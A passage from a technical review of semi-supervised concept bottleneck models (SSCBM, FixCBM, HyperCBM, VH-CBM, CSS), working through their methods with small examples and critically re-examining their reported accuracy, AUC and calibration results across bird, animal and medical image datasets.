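with λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. (A hard threshold has no slope for training to follow, so the concept vectors can learn from this loss only if the code uses the scores before the threshold or some smooth substitute.)

Hu and colleagues added the heatmaps because they found that concept predictions often depended on irrelevant parts of the image. Averaging over the whole grid may not fix this problem. Suppose a concept vector has a similarity of 0.9 with the cells that show the concept and 0.1 with all others. The matching cells would have to cover more than 62% of the image for the average to reach the threshold of 0.6. A bird's eye might fill one cell in a hundred, which gives an average of 0.11. A concept such as "black eye" can pass the threshold only if its vector also resembles the features of the rest of the bird and the background.

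### What a tenth of the labels achieves

Hu and colleagues tested SSCBM on four datasets and varied the number of labelled images. Each cell gives concept accuracy, then task accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | One image per class | 5% labelled | 10% labelled | 20% labelled | Ordinary CEM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 89.0 / 66.7 | 90.0 / 67.4 | 90.9 / 67.7 | 92.1 / 70.1 | 96.4 / 79.8 |
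| AwA2 | 85.1 / 89.0 | 95.4 / 89.4 | 96.5 / 89.8 | 96.8 / 90.4 | 95.9 / 87.0 |
| WBCAtt | 91.5 / 99.1 | 93.5 / 99.6 | 94.0 / 99.7 | 94.4 / 99.7 | 95.3 / 99.7 |
| 7-point | 66.6 / 66.8 | 71.0 / 68.8 | 73.7 / 70.1 | 76.5 / 74.6 | 77.2 / 75.9 |

In the abstract's averages of the 10% column, concept accuracy is 2.44 points below the best fully supervised baseline and task accuracy is 3.93 points below. If the baseline is the CEM throughout, the table gives the same gap for concept accuracy but 3.79 points for task accuracy.

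The averages hide large differences between datasets. On CUB, SSCBM scores 5.5 points lower than the fully supervised CEM on concept accuracy and 12.2 points lower on task accuracy. It gets about 10 of the 112 concepts wrong per bird, compared with about 4 for the CEM. On AwA2, SSCBM does better than the CEM with all the labels, which offsets part of the loss on CUB. WBCAtt also lowers the average loss in task accuracy, because every method that Hu and colleagues trained on its concept labels identified the cell type in more than 98% of cases, so their accuracies differed by less than 2 points.

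The number of labelled images per class at a labelled ratio of 10% also varies by dataset. It is 3 for the birds, 9 for the skin lesions, 60 for the mammals and 124 for the blood cells. One photograph per bird species is already about 4% of the training set, so the first two columns of the CUB row are closer together than they look.

Hu and colleagues compared SSCBM with a CBM and a CEM that they trained on the neighbours' pseudo-labels alone. With 10% of the bird photographs labelled, the CBM had a concept accuracy of 85.0% and the CEM 84.0%, just above the 80% that always answering "absent" would achieve. Their task accuracies differed far more, at 9.8% for the CBM and 63.1% for the CEM. A CEM's concept vectors can carry information about the species even when its concept predictions are inaccurate, so the task accuracy of a semi-supervised CEM is poor evidence that it has learned the concepts.

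On AwA2, SSCBM had lower task accuracy than the CBM with neighbours' pseudo-labels at every labelled ratio, for example 89.8% against 91.0% with a tenth of the labels.

### Which pseudo-labels matter?

Hu and colleagues also ran SSCBM with one set of pseudo-labels removed at a time. Each time, the alignment loss compared the remaining set with the model's own concept predictions. They write that removing the neighbours' labels makes the model significantly worse, but their table shows the opposite. The rows below give concept accuracy in per cent at a labelled ratio of 10%. The last column gives the score of a model that always answers "absent".

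| Dataset | Full SSCBM | Without neighbours' labels | Without heatmap labels | Always "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 90.9 | 91.0 | 80.6 | 80 |
| WBCAtt | 94.0 | 92.9 | 60.5 | 65 |
| 7-point | 73.7 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 63 |

(The baselines for the two medical datasets follow from how the experiments encoded the concepts. The 11 attributes of a blood cell became 31 yes/no columns, one per possible value. Each cell has one value per attribute, so 20 of the 31 columns are always "absent". For skin lesions, seven criteria became 19 columns, and 12 of them are "absent" if the encoding was the same.)

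On birds, removing the neighbours' labels changed almost nothing, while removing the heatmap labels left the model scoring about as well as one that always gives the same answer. On the medical data, the score fell below that level. The paper's text, however, says the neighbours matter most. Someone may have swapped the table's two column headings, but the text also says that removing the heatmaps has a similar effect, which a swap would not explain. A later experiment, described below, supports the table as printed, because models trained on neighbours' labels did badly there too.

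Neighbours' labels can do harm because they may come from the wrong species. If a fifth of the concepts are present on average, the concept lists of two unrelated species differ on up to 32% of concepts (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Labels from an unrelated bird may thus be only 68% correct, while marking every concept absent would be 80% correct on average. When only one photograph per species has labels, the two nearest labelled photographs always belong to different species, so at least one is from the wrong species.

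### Agreement between two views of an image

*Concept-Consistent Semi-Supervised Learning for Concept Bottleneck Models via Confidence-Guided Pseudo-Label Propagation*, an anonymous manuscript from 2026, drops both the neighbours and the heatmaps. Its method, FixCBM, takes its pseudo-labels from the model's own predictions and adapts FixMatch, a well-known method for ordinary image classification. It also starts from a CEM. For each unlabelled image, it proceeds as follows:

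1. It makes a weakly altered copy, with a random flip and crop, and lets the model predict a probability qᵢ for each concept.
2. It rounds each probability to a pseudo-label ĉᵢ, which is 1 if qᵢ ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
3. It computes a confidence, max(qᵢ, 1 − qᵢ), and sets a mask mᵢ to 1 if the confidence reaches a threshold τ and to 0 if it doesn't. On CUB, τ was 0.876.
4. It makes a strongly altered copy with RandAugment, a procedure that applies randomly chosen distortions, and trains the model to predict the surviving pseudo-labels from that copy.

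For k concepts, the consistency loss of one image is

L_con = (1/k) · Σᵢ mᵢ · BCE(pᵢ, ĉᵢ)

where pᵢ is the prediction for the strongly altered copy and BCE is the binary cross-entropy. The full loss adds this term to the task loss on all images and the concept loss on the labelled ones. Its weight grows in a straight line from zero to its maximum over the first ten epochs (passes through the training data). This warm-up gives the model time to learn something from the real labels before it starts learning from its own guesses.

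For the magpie in deep shade, the model gave 0.9 for "black back", 0.2 for "white belly" and 0.3 for "long tail", so the confidences are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Only "black back" passes the threshold, so the mask removes the two wrong guesses and the model doesn't reinforce them. If the model gives 0.6 for "black back" on the strongly altered copy, the loss is −ln(0.6)/3, or 0.17. If it had given 0.1 for "white belly", its confidence would have been 0.9, and the mistake would have passed the mask and become a training label.

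Predictions for rare concepts can pass the mask without any evidence from the image. If a concept occurs in 5% of images, a model that has learned only this frequency predicts 0.05 for every image. Its confidence that the concept is absent is then 0.95, so FixCBM labels the concept "absent" in every image. The same can happen with any concept that occurs in fewer than 12.4% of images. During training on CUB, the share of predictions that passed the mask rose to about 55% by the tenth epoch and then settled between 70% and 75%. The manuscript interprets the rise as a sign that the pseudo-labels improved, but the rise shows only that the model became more confident.

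The choice of distortions also matters. Several of RandAugment's standard operations change colours, and most bird concepts are colours. If a distortion turns a yellow belly grey while the pseudo-label remains "yellow belly", the model has to infer the label from something other than the belly, such as the bird's species.

### How much does the consistency loss add?

The table gives concept accuracy and task accuracy from the FixCBM manuscript at a labelled ratio of 10%. The last column repeats the fully supervised CEM results of Hu and colleagues.

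| Dataset | SSCBM | FixCBM | CEM, all labels | CEM, all labels (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 90.1 / 66.8 | 91.6 / 75.9 | 92.3 / 69.0 | 96.4 / 79.8 |
| AwA2 | 95.7 / 88.6 | 97.4 / 90.6 | 91.3 / 90.2 | 95.9 / 87.0 |
| WBCAtt | 94.1 / 99.6 | 94.9 / 99.7 | 87.1 / 99.8 | 95.3 / 99.7 |
| 7-point | 69.6 / 66.6 | 74.3 / 67.1 | 55.5 / 62.5 | 77.2 / 75.9 |

With 10% of the labels, FixCBM has a higher concept accuracy on CUB than the fully supervised CBM (89.0%), but is 0.7 points behind the fully supervised CEM. According to the abstract, it beats both at 10%, but it overtakes the CEM only with 20% of the labels, when it reaches 92.7%.

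On the other three datasets, FixCBM beats the CEM trained on all the labels by 6 to 19 points of concept accuracy. Ten times as many correct labels should not make a model that much worse. On skin lesions, the manuscript's supervised CEM scores 55.5%, below the 65.4% of its own CEM trained on a tenth of the labels plus neighbours' pseudo-labels. The CEM of Hu and colleagues does far better on the same data. Most likely, the manuscript's supervised models were badly trained or the two teams prepared the data differently. Either way, these results are weak evidence that FixCBM is better than full supervision. Its concept accuracy is below that of Hu and colleagues' CEM by 4.8 points on CUB and 2.8 on skin lesions.

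The manuscript's most useful results come from its tests of individual components. All the models below were trained with concept labels for a tenth of the CUB training images, and all values are percentages.

| Training on the unlabelled images | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels only, no pseudo-labels | 90.7 | 69.4 |
| Neighbours' pseudo-labels | 83.2 | 58.8 |
| SSCBM | 90.1 | 66.8 |
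| FixCBM without the confidence mask | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| FixCBM without warm-up | 90.6 | 71.6 |
| FixCBM with two weakly altered copies | 90.6 | 70.9 |
| Full FixCBM | 91.6 | 75.9 |

A CEM that ignores the missing concept labels reaches 90.65%, more than SSCBM and far more than the model trained on neighbours' labels. SSCBM's large lead over the neighbour-based models in Hu and colleagues' comparison may therefore come mostly from avoiding the damage those labels do. Hu and colleagues did not report a model trained without any pseudo-labels, so their results can't confirm this or rule it out.

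The full consistency loss adds 0.92 points of concept accuracy, or about one more correct concept per bird if there are 112 concepts. Leaving out any one of the mask, the warm-up or the strong distortions removes the whole gain. The manuscript averages over three runs but gives no spread. It also reports both 83.16% and 84.11% for what should be the same neighbour-based model at the same labelled ratio, a difference as large as the gain. Across the five labelled ratios tested on CUB, FixCBM's lead over SSCBM in concept accuracy ranges from zero to 1.5 points.

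The gain in task accuracy is more convincing, at 6.5 points over the model without pseudo-labels and between 4.6 and 10.6 points over SSCBM. But the CEM with a tenth of the concept labels and no pseudo-labels identified about as many birds (69.4%) as the one with all the concept labels (69.0%), so the number of concept labels hardly affected task accuracy on this dataset. The consistency loss seems to help mainly as general protection against overfitting. FixCBM also needs less memory than SSCBM (5.1 gigabytes instead of 14.3), although each epoch takes slightly longer.

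### Copying labels within a class

Both methods train the label predictor on the task labels of images without concept labels, but neither uses those task labels to infer the missing concept labels. On CUB and AwA2, doing so would solve the problem entirely.

Suppose the concept labels are class-level, so that every training image i has the labels cᵢ = T[yᵢ], where yᵢ is its task label and the table T contains one list of concepts per class. Suppose also that at least one image of every class has concept labels. An unlabelled image with task label y then has the same concept labels, T[y], as any labelled image of its class, so copying them recovers the labels that the experimenter hid without error. In the toy table, photographs 3 and 4 are both crows and photograph 3 is labelled, so if the labels are class-level, the labels of photograph 4 are 1, 0 and 0. SSCBM's average over neighbours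 gave 1, 0.25 and 0.25 because it searched among all labelled images and included a magpie.

Copying completes the label table, so an ordinary CEM trained on it should match the fully supervised result. On Hu and colleagues' bird data, that would be 96.4% concept accuracy and 79.8% task accuracy from one labelled photograph per species, compared with 89.0% and 66.7% for SSCBM. Neither Hu and colleagues nor the FixCBM manuscript includes this baseline.

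Whether it applies depends on how each team prepared its labels. AwA2's labels are certainly class-level, because the dataset has only one list of attributes per animal class. SSCBM's CUB labels were almost certainly class-level too. Hu and colleagues used 112 concepts and prepared them as in the original CEM work, which *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* lists among those that give all images of a species the same labels by majority vote. The available code is consistent with this. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, a loader adapted from the code of the CEM and of Koh and colleagues, reads the training, validation and test labels from files in a folder called "class_attr_data_10".

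The FixCBM manuscript is less clear, since it describes CUB as having 312 binary concepts, though this may only describe the raw dataset. If the experiments used the 312 original per-image labels, copying would not be exact, but the results would also look much weaker. Workers answered 28 questions per photograph. If they chose about one option for each, about 9% of the 312 labels are "present", so always answering "absent" would score about 91%, roughly the same as FixCBM.

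"Exact" here means identical to the dataset's labels, including those for body parts that the photograph doesn't show. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the researchers had to exclude photographs with such labels from a user study on two species of sparrow.

Semi-supervised learning also compares worse on labelling effort than the labelled ratio suggests. Labelling three photographs of each bird species takes 67,200 judgements, three times as many as filling in the full species table, which has 22,400 cells. On AwA2, labelling 60 images per class would take 255,000 judgements, while the full class table has 4,250 cells.

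Experiments that hide class-level labels also give the model more information than a real annotator could. When such an experiment reveals the labels of one magpie photograph, it reveals the majority vote over some 60 photographs. Saralajew and colleagues note that a photograph's original labels come from a single annotator. A project with per-image labels for a few birds would therefore have to copy noisy and incomplete descriptions, and the semi-supervised methods would have to learn from them too. The published CUB results don't show how well either approach would work.

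*Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) trains a model on the assumption that images of the same class share the same concepts. It starts from the concept scores of CLIP, which tends to attribute a bird's main colour to all of its body parts. Training pulls the scores of images from the same class together, pushes those of different classes apart, and then uses a few labelled examples to match the scores to the concepts. This lets a few labels cover many images, but it also trains the model to ignore differences between birds of the same species, which encourages the lookup shortcut.

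### When images of a class differ

Copying fails on WBCAtt and the 7-point data, where people labelled each cell or lesion individually, so filling in the missing labels is a real problem for semi-supervised learning. Two neutrophils, a common type of white blood cell, can have differently shaped nuclei, and two melanomas can have different pigment patterns. Each dataset has only five classes, so one labelled image per class would provide five descriptions for the whole dataset.

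A weaker form of copying that is still worth trying is to give each unlabelled image the most common value of each concept among the labelled images of its class. Hu and colleagues and the FixCBM manuscript don't report this either, and it might do well on blood cells. With only five labelled cells, one of each type, SSCBM had a concept accuracy of 91.5% on WBCAtt, compared with 95.3% for the CEM with all the labels. A model can hardly learn from five cells how a concept varies within a type, so most of that 91.5% probably comes from differences between the types, which the task labels reveal.

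The skin lesions are a harder test. With five labelled lesions, SSCBM's 66.6% is only a few points above the 63% for always answering "absent". With 20% of the labels it reached 76.5%, close to the 77.2% of the fully supervised CEM. This is the best evidence for SSCBM in the four datasets, since class-level copying can't explain it. However, always answering "absent" scores only 14 points below the fully supervised CEM, so missing labels had little room to lower accuracy.

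In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) introduce HyperCBM, a method designed for such medical data. They argue that SSCBM finds neighbours using features learned from everyday photographs, which suit ultrasound images poorly. HyperCBM still uses neighbours and the alignment loss but adds two hypergraphs, which are graphs where one link can connect more than two items.

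The first hypergraph connects concepts. For each image, HyperCBM compares the CEM's concept vectors and groups every concept with those whose vectors are most similar. It then updates the vectors, which form the rows of a matrix C:

C_new = C + σ(D_v⁻¹ H W D_e⁻¹ Hᵀ C Θ)

The matrix H records which concept belongs to which group. Read from right to left, the formula transforms the vectors with a learned matrix Θ, averages them within each group (D_e⁻¹ Hᵀ), weights the groups by their estimated importance (W), and passes the weighted averages back to the concepts in each group (D_v⁻¹ H). σ is a simple non-linear function. The vector for one sign thus also contains information about signs that tend to occur with it, which can help predict the sign but makes it harder to say what the vector stands for.

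The second hypergraph connects positions within an image. HyperCBM groups positions with similar features and averages over each group, which reduces the effect of isolated noise in an ultrasound scan. It then compares the smoothed features of labelled and unlabelled images to compute pseudo-labels, using inverse-distance weights as SSCBM does, but with straight-line distances. After every epoch, it uses what the model has learned from the medical images to update the encoder that finds the neighbours.

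Yang and colleagues tested HyperCBM on three datasets. The first is a new collection of 671 ultrasound scans of placenta accreta spectrum (PAS), a dangerous condition in which the placenta attaches too deeply. A medical AI model proposed concepts for this dataset, and two senior radiologists confirmed the 45 that were used. The second, BrEaST, has 254 ultrasound images of breast lesions and 7 concepts. The third consists of 3,205 photographs from SkinCon, with 22 concepts. The team trained each model five times. The results below are for a labelled ratio of 10%, and an AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

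| Dataset | Concept accuracy (%), SSCBM | Concept accuracy (%), HyperCBM | Concept AUC, SSCBM | Concept AUC, HyperCBM | Concept AUC, HyperCBM with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAS | 73.8 | 81.6 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| BrEaST | 71.4 | 72.5 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SkinCon | 88.0 | 88.3 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

On the placenta scans, HyperCBM clearly beat SSCBM, by 7.8 points of accuracy and 0.08 of AUC, with only about 47 labelled training scans. An ordinary CBM also beat SSCBM on these scans, with 77.5% accuracy and an AUC of 0.58. On the other two datasets, the differences between HyperCBM and SSCBM are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The BrEaST test set has only about 51 images, so one diagnosis changes a run's task accuracy by two points. With 80% of the labels, HyperCBM's task accuracy on BrEaST was 64.7%, about ten points lower than with 40%.

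Yang and colleagues also tested the two hypergraphs separately on the placenta scans. Concept accuracy was 73.6% with neither, 80.4% with only the concept hypergraph, 80.6% with only the image hypergraph and its improved pseudo-labels, and 81.6% with both. Either one alone provides most of the gain, and the extra point from combining them is about the size of the variation between runs.

Of these teams, only Yang and colleagues report concept AUC, and their AUCs are much less encouraging than their accuracies. On SkinCon, with a tenth of the labels, all the semi-supervised models had concept accuracies of about 88%, only two points below full supervision, but their AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. When the team labelled 1% of the training images, about 22 photographs, HyperCBM still had a concept accuracy of 86.1%, but its AUC was 0.505, so it could barely tell images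 with a sign from images without it.

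## How far do a few hundred labels go with a pretrained model?

SSCBM and HyperCBM use a pretrained encoder to find similar images, but they still train a full concept predictor. Freezing the pretrained model and fitting a small classifier for each concept on the model's embeddings takes less compute. If the encoder places similar images close together, a few hundred expert labels may be enough to locate the concepts in its embedding space.

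A VLM can also score concepts without expert labels, but its scores for single images are unreliable. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that CLIP often gave higher scores to images without a concept than to images with it, with failure rates of 40–50%. Debole and colleagues (2025) found that VLM labels can differ markedly from manual ones even when experts write the concept descriptions. The embeddings behind these scores may still be good. For example, CLIP might place white-bellied birds close together while its vector for the phrase "white belly" points elsewhere. Expert labels can then correct the direction.

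### One linear probe per concept

The simplest method is a linear probe, a logistic regression on the embedding z of an image:

p(concept present) = σ(w · z + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A linear probe learns w from labelled images. Scoring with a phrase uses much the same formula. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) explains that the text encoder's vector for the phrase replaces w.

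Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for how white the bird is overall and one for how much whiter its belly is than the rest. A magpie might be at (0.3, 0.9), and a pale bird with a dark belly at (0.7, −0.6). If the phrase vector is (1, 0.2), the magpie scores 0.48 and the pale bird 0.58, so the pale bird wrongly ranks higher. A probe with w = (0.5, 1) gives the same two embeddings scores of 1.05 and −0.25.

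Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, estimated how many labelled images a phrase is worth. They worked with class names rather than concepts. In their model, the best estimate of a class's centre is

m = (n · x̄ + κ · t) / (n + κ)

where x̄ is the average embedding of n labelled images, t is the embedding of the class name, and κ is the number of images that the name is worth. For models like CLIP, they measured a κ of 4 to 8. If a concept occurs in a fifth of 340 labelled images, it has 68 positive examples, and a phrase worth 4 to 8 images would get only 6% to 11% of the weight. A phrase such as "white belly" is probably worth less than a class name, since CLIP handles such details poorly. With a few hundred labels, then, little is lost by ignoring the text.

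Linear probes can easily overfit when labels are scarce. A common version of CLIP represents an image with 512 numbers, and in that many dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate 340 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. A probe can therefore fit its training labels without learning the concept, and unless a penalty keeps its weights small, its probabilities will be too close to 0 and 1.

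### Two labelled photographs and a query

A Gaussian process (GP) predicts from the similarity between a new example and the labelled ones, and also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Suppose the embedding is a single number. One labelled photograph, at 0, shows a white belly and has the score +1. Another, at 2, shows a dark belly and has the score −1. A function called the kernel converts distance into similarity:

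k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / 2)

A new photograph at 0.5 has a similarity of 0.88 to the first photograph and 0.32 to the second. These two numbers form the vector k. The matrix K contains the similarities among the labelled photographs, which are 1 for each with itself and 0.14 between the two. With the known scores in a vector y, the prediction is

mean = kᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance = 1 − kᵀ K⁻¹ k

Multiplying by K⁻¹ prevents near-identical labelled examples from counting twice. Here the first photograph gets a weight of 0.854 and the second 0.209. The predicted score is therefore 0.854 − 0.209 = 0.645, with a variance of 0.18 (a standard deviation of 0.42), so the belly is probably white.

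A photograph at 6 resembles neither example. Its predicted score is almost exactly 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the same as before anyone had labelled anything. A straight line through the two labelled points would give it −5, a very confident "absent". (If the labels may contain errors, one adds a noise term to the diagonal of K, and the predictions no longer pass exactly through the known scores.)

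*Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) applies GPs to concepts in this way. In one example, the estimated probability that a picture showed a rabbit was 0.96 with one labelled rabbit. Adding a dog as a negative example reduced it to 0.6, because the pretrained model placed rabbits and dogs close together. On Shapes3D, the method ranked images about as well as linear probes did, and both needed as few as ten labelled images for colour concepts.

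The GP's advantage was in its probabilities. Wang and colleagues randomly changed half of the positive labels to negative, so the correct probability for the originally positive images was 0.5. An ensemble of 100 linear probes gave extreme probabilities once it had eight or more labelled images, while the GP's predictions centred on 0.5.

### How VH-CBM works

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues built a complete CBM on this idea. They call it VH-CBM, for "Vision-plus-Human-guided". Training has three steps:

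1. A frozen encoder computes the embedding of every training image.
2. For each concept, a group of GPs learns from the images with concept labels. There is one GP per possible value, such as "red" and "blue" for a colour.
3. The GPs score the concepts in all training images, and a linear label predictor learns the task from these scores.

A new image passes through the encoder, the GPs and the label predictor in turn. The concept names determine what the experts label, but the model never uses the names' text embeddings, so it also works with an image encoder that has no matching text encoder.

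The GP for value j of concept i uses the kernel

Kᵢⱼ(z, z′) = αᵢⱼ² · exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2ρᵢⱼ²))

This is the kernel from the example above with two adjustable numbers. The length scale ρ sets how far a label's influence reaches, and α sets how large the scores can become. Training fits both for each value, so a concept that forms one broad region can have a larger ρ than one scattered over many small clusters.

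GPs of this kind predict numbers, but an expert gives a category. VH-CBM converts one into the other with a transformation based on the Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. For the value that the expert chose, let a = 1 + ε, and for every other value let a = ε, where ε is small. The GP then learns the target

log a − v/2, with noise variance v = log(1/a + 1)

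If ε is 0.01, the chosen value has a target of −0.33 with a variance of 0.69, and every other value has a target of −6.91 with a variance of 4.62. With two possible values, a GP that matched both targets exactly would give the chosen value a probability of 99.9%. Because the second variance is larger, the GP's output can be far from −6.91 when similar images have a different label.

For each concept, VH-CBM then mixes the scores s of its values with a learned matrix A and turns them into probabilities:

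p(cᵢ = j | z) = E[softmax(Aᵢᵀ sᵢ(z))ⱼ]

The softmax makes the probabilities of all values add up to 1, so evidence for "red" counts against "blue". The E stands for an average over the GPs' predicted distribution of scores. For a yes/no concept, if the score for "present" is 3 higher than the score for "absent", the probability of "present" is 0.95 when that difference is certain, but only about 0.8 when its standard deviation is also 3. This averaging makes predictions for unfamiliar images less confident.

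The label predictor is a linear layer on the same scores, again averaged over the GPs' uncertainty:

p(y | z) = E[softmax(Wᵀ Aᵀ s(z) + b)_y]

Fitting the GPs took about 45 minutes per round on an A100 data-centre graphics card for CUB and CelebA, and 2 minutes for the smallest dataset. Linear probes are much faster. Bensaid and colleagues fitted theirs in 0.1 seconds on average, once they had computed the embeddings.

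### What 340 labelled images achieved

Debole and colleagues started with 40 randomly chosen images labelled on every concept. In each of five rounds, they added labels equivalent to 60 more images, for a total of 340. They ran everything three times, using embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone. VH-CBM chose which concepts to label by their uncertainty, while the other methods received complete labels for random images. When VH-CBM was also given labels for random images, its final concept F1 changed by at most 0.04 in either direction.

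The four datasets were Shapes3D, CelebA, CUB and Derma. Derma contains about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions. Its seven "concepts" are lesion types, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

The table gives macro F1 for the concepts, then AUC. Always answering "absent" would give a macro F1 of about 0.45 and an AUC of 0.5. The last column shows the best of three models whose concept labels came only from a VLM.

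| Dataset | Images labelled | VH-CBM, CLIP | VH-CBM, DINO | CBM, 340 images | CBM, all labels | VLM labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.71% | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.77 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.72 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.81 | 0.77 / 0.93 | 0.58 / 0.68 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.91 | 0.42 / 0.57 |
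| CUB | 7.0% | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.91 |

The percentages differ only because the datasets do. In every case, the experts' work is equivalent to 340 images.

VH-CBM had a higher concept F1 than the CBM with the same number of labels on all four datasets, by 0.05 to 0.19. Its lead in AUC was smaller, and close to zero on CelebA (0.82 or 0.83 compared with 0.81). Since AUC doesn't depend on cut-offs, most of VH-CBM's advantage on CelebA probably comes from better-placed cut-offs rather than from recognizing concepts better. CelebA is also the only one of the four datasets with real photographs, several concepts per image and labels that vary freely within a class. AUC on CelebA was 0.1 lower with 340 labelled images than for the CBM trained on 25,000.

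Besides the experts' labels, Debole and colleagues used a labelled validation set, with 1,200 images for CUB and 5,000 for CelebA, to tune every method's settings by concept F1. Someone with only 340 labelled images would have to set some of them aside for tuning. The loss may be small if there are few settings to choose. Bensaid and colleagues had two, and choosing them on much smaller validation sets changed no average by more than 0.3 points.

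The models differ most in calibration. On a measure where 0 is perfect, VH-CBM had errors of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for the CBMs and 0.14 to 0.89 for the models with VLM labels. The CBM figures look odd, because the fully labelled CBM identified the concepts in Shapes3D almost perfectly and still had an error of 0.38. Since only 14% of the labels there are positive, an error that large must come mainly from giving absent concepts much too high a probability. Giving rare concepts extra weight in training, as Debole and colleagues did on imbalanced datasets, can cause this, and so can a mistake in scaling the scores. Rescaling the scores using a few labelled images might remove most of the error.

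Linear probes are a better comparison for calibration because they use the same CLIP embeddings. Their calibration error was 0.02 on Shapes3D, slightly lower than VH-CBM's 0.03, and 0.07 on Derma. It was 0.23 on CUB and 0.28 on CelebA, so the GPs improved calibration considerably on the two datasets with the most yes/no concepts.

### Labelling method or backbone?

With DINO embeddings and 7% of the images labelled, VH-CBM had a higher concept F1 on CUB than the CBM with all the labels (0.89 compared with 0.86). But the fully labelled CBM had the better AUC, and the two models used different backbones, so the result doesn't show that the other 93% of the labels were unnecessary.

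The CBM used ResNet18, a small network from 2016, pretrained on ImageNet. For birds, Debole and colleagues used a version fine-tuned on CUB. It passes 200 numbers to the concept layer, the same as the number of species, so the concepts had to be predicted from what look like species scores. VH-CBM could use embeddings from much larger and newer models. The original CBM of Koh and colleagues, which had a different backbone, reached a concept F1 of 0.92 on CUB, higher than that of either model here.

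VH-CBM's results depend heavily on the backbone. Replacing CLIP with DINO raised its concept F1 on CUB from 0.82 to 0.89, with the same method and number of labels. With DINO, it led the fully labelled CBM by less than half that gain, and with CLIP it did not lead. The change of encoder also raised species F1 from 0.80 to 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the fully labelled CBM.

Bensaid and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary image classification, averaged over 11 datasets. With one labelled image per class, their simple probe was 71.1% accurate on CLIP embeddings and 82.7% on those of PE-Core, a newer encoder of the same size. They also ran several more elaborate methods on the same embeddings, and none was materially better. A plain linear probe on DINOv3 embeddings, using no text, was 62.0% accurate with one image per class, 83.1% with eight and 86.2% with sixteen.

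Debole and colleagues isolated the effect of the labelling method by comparing VH-CBM with linear probes on the same embeddings. VH-CBM had the higher concept F1 in six of eight combinations of dataset and encoder. In the other two, CelebA and Derma with DINO, the probes matched or slightly exceeded it. When VH-CBM also had to learn from random images, it was ahead in only four of the eight combinations at 340 images, although it did better with fewer. GPs thus seem most useful when labels are very scarce or when a user needs trustworthy probabilities. For concept accuracy with several hundred labelled images, a linear probe is often about as good.

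Holding the embeddings fixed also gives a better estimate of how many labels one can save. On CUB with CLIP, VH-CBM scored about 3 F1 points below a linear probe trained on all the labels, so labelling 14 times as many images would add little with these embeddings.

Part of this saving is specific to CUB, however. Its concept labels are set by species, so an encoder that places birds of the same species together makes it easy to spread a species' whole list of labels. DINO may do better than CLIP for this reason. A random draw of 340 training photographs covers about 166 of the 200 species, so copying labels within each species would give about 83% of the training images the correct list without any GP. Debole and colleagues do not test this baseline.

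### Correcting CLIP's scores

VH-CBM discards the phrases, but *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps them and learns a correction. Its method, called contrastive semi-supervised learning (CSS), computes the concept scores C of an image x as

C = E_I(x) · E_T(T)ᵀ + LN(E*_I(x)) · W

The first term is CLIP's usual similarity between the image and each phrase in T. The second is a linear layer W on more detailed image features E*_I, after a normalisation step LN. The second term is in effect a set of linear probes added to the text scores.

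CSS trains W and a linear label predictor together on three losses. The first is the ordinary task loss. The second compares the concept scores with the expert's labels and is zero for images without any. The third, the contrastive loss, uses pairs of images i and j from the same class:

L = −log( exp(sim(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)/τ) / Σ_{m≠i} exp(sim(Cᵢ, Cₘ)/τ) )

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two lists of concept scores, the sum runs over the other images in the batch, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.5, and a magpie's scores have a similarity of 0.9 to another magpie's and similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 to those of two other birds. The loss is 0.50. If the similarity between the two magpies' scores fell to 0.5, the loss would rise to 0.90.

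The next table compares CSS with a CBM that uses CLIP's uncorrected scores. RIVAL is a dataset of everyday objects and animals with 18 concepts. All accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concept accuracy, CLIP | Concept accuracy, CSS | Task accuracy, CLIP | Task accuracy, CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 9 | 24.4 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 81.5 |
| RIVAL | 8 | 58.9 | 77.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 |
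| AwA2 | 10 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 90.1 | 93.2 |

The improvements are large, but the concept accuracies are not comparable with others reported for CUB. Always predicting "absent" would be correct for about 90% of its 312 attributes, so accuracies of 24% or 64% must come from a different measure, which the paper does not define. It may be the share of the highest-scoring concepts that are present in the image. That would fit the concept loss, which applies a softmax across all the concepts of an image and so trains the model to rank them rather than estimate the probability of each one.

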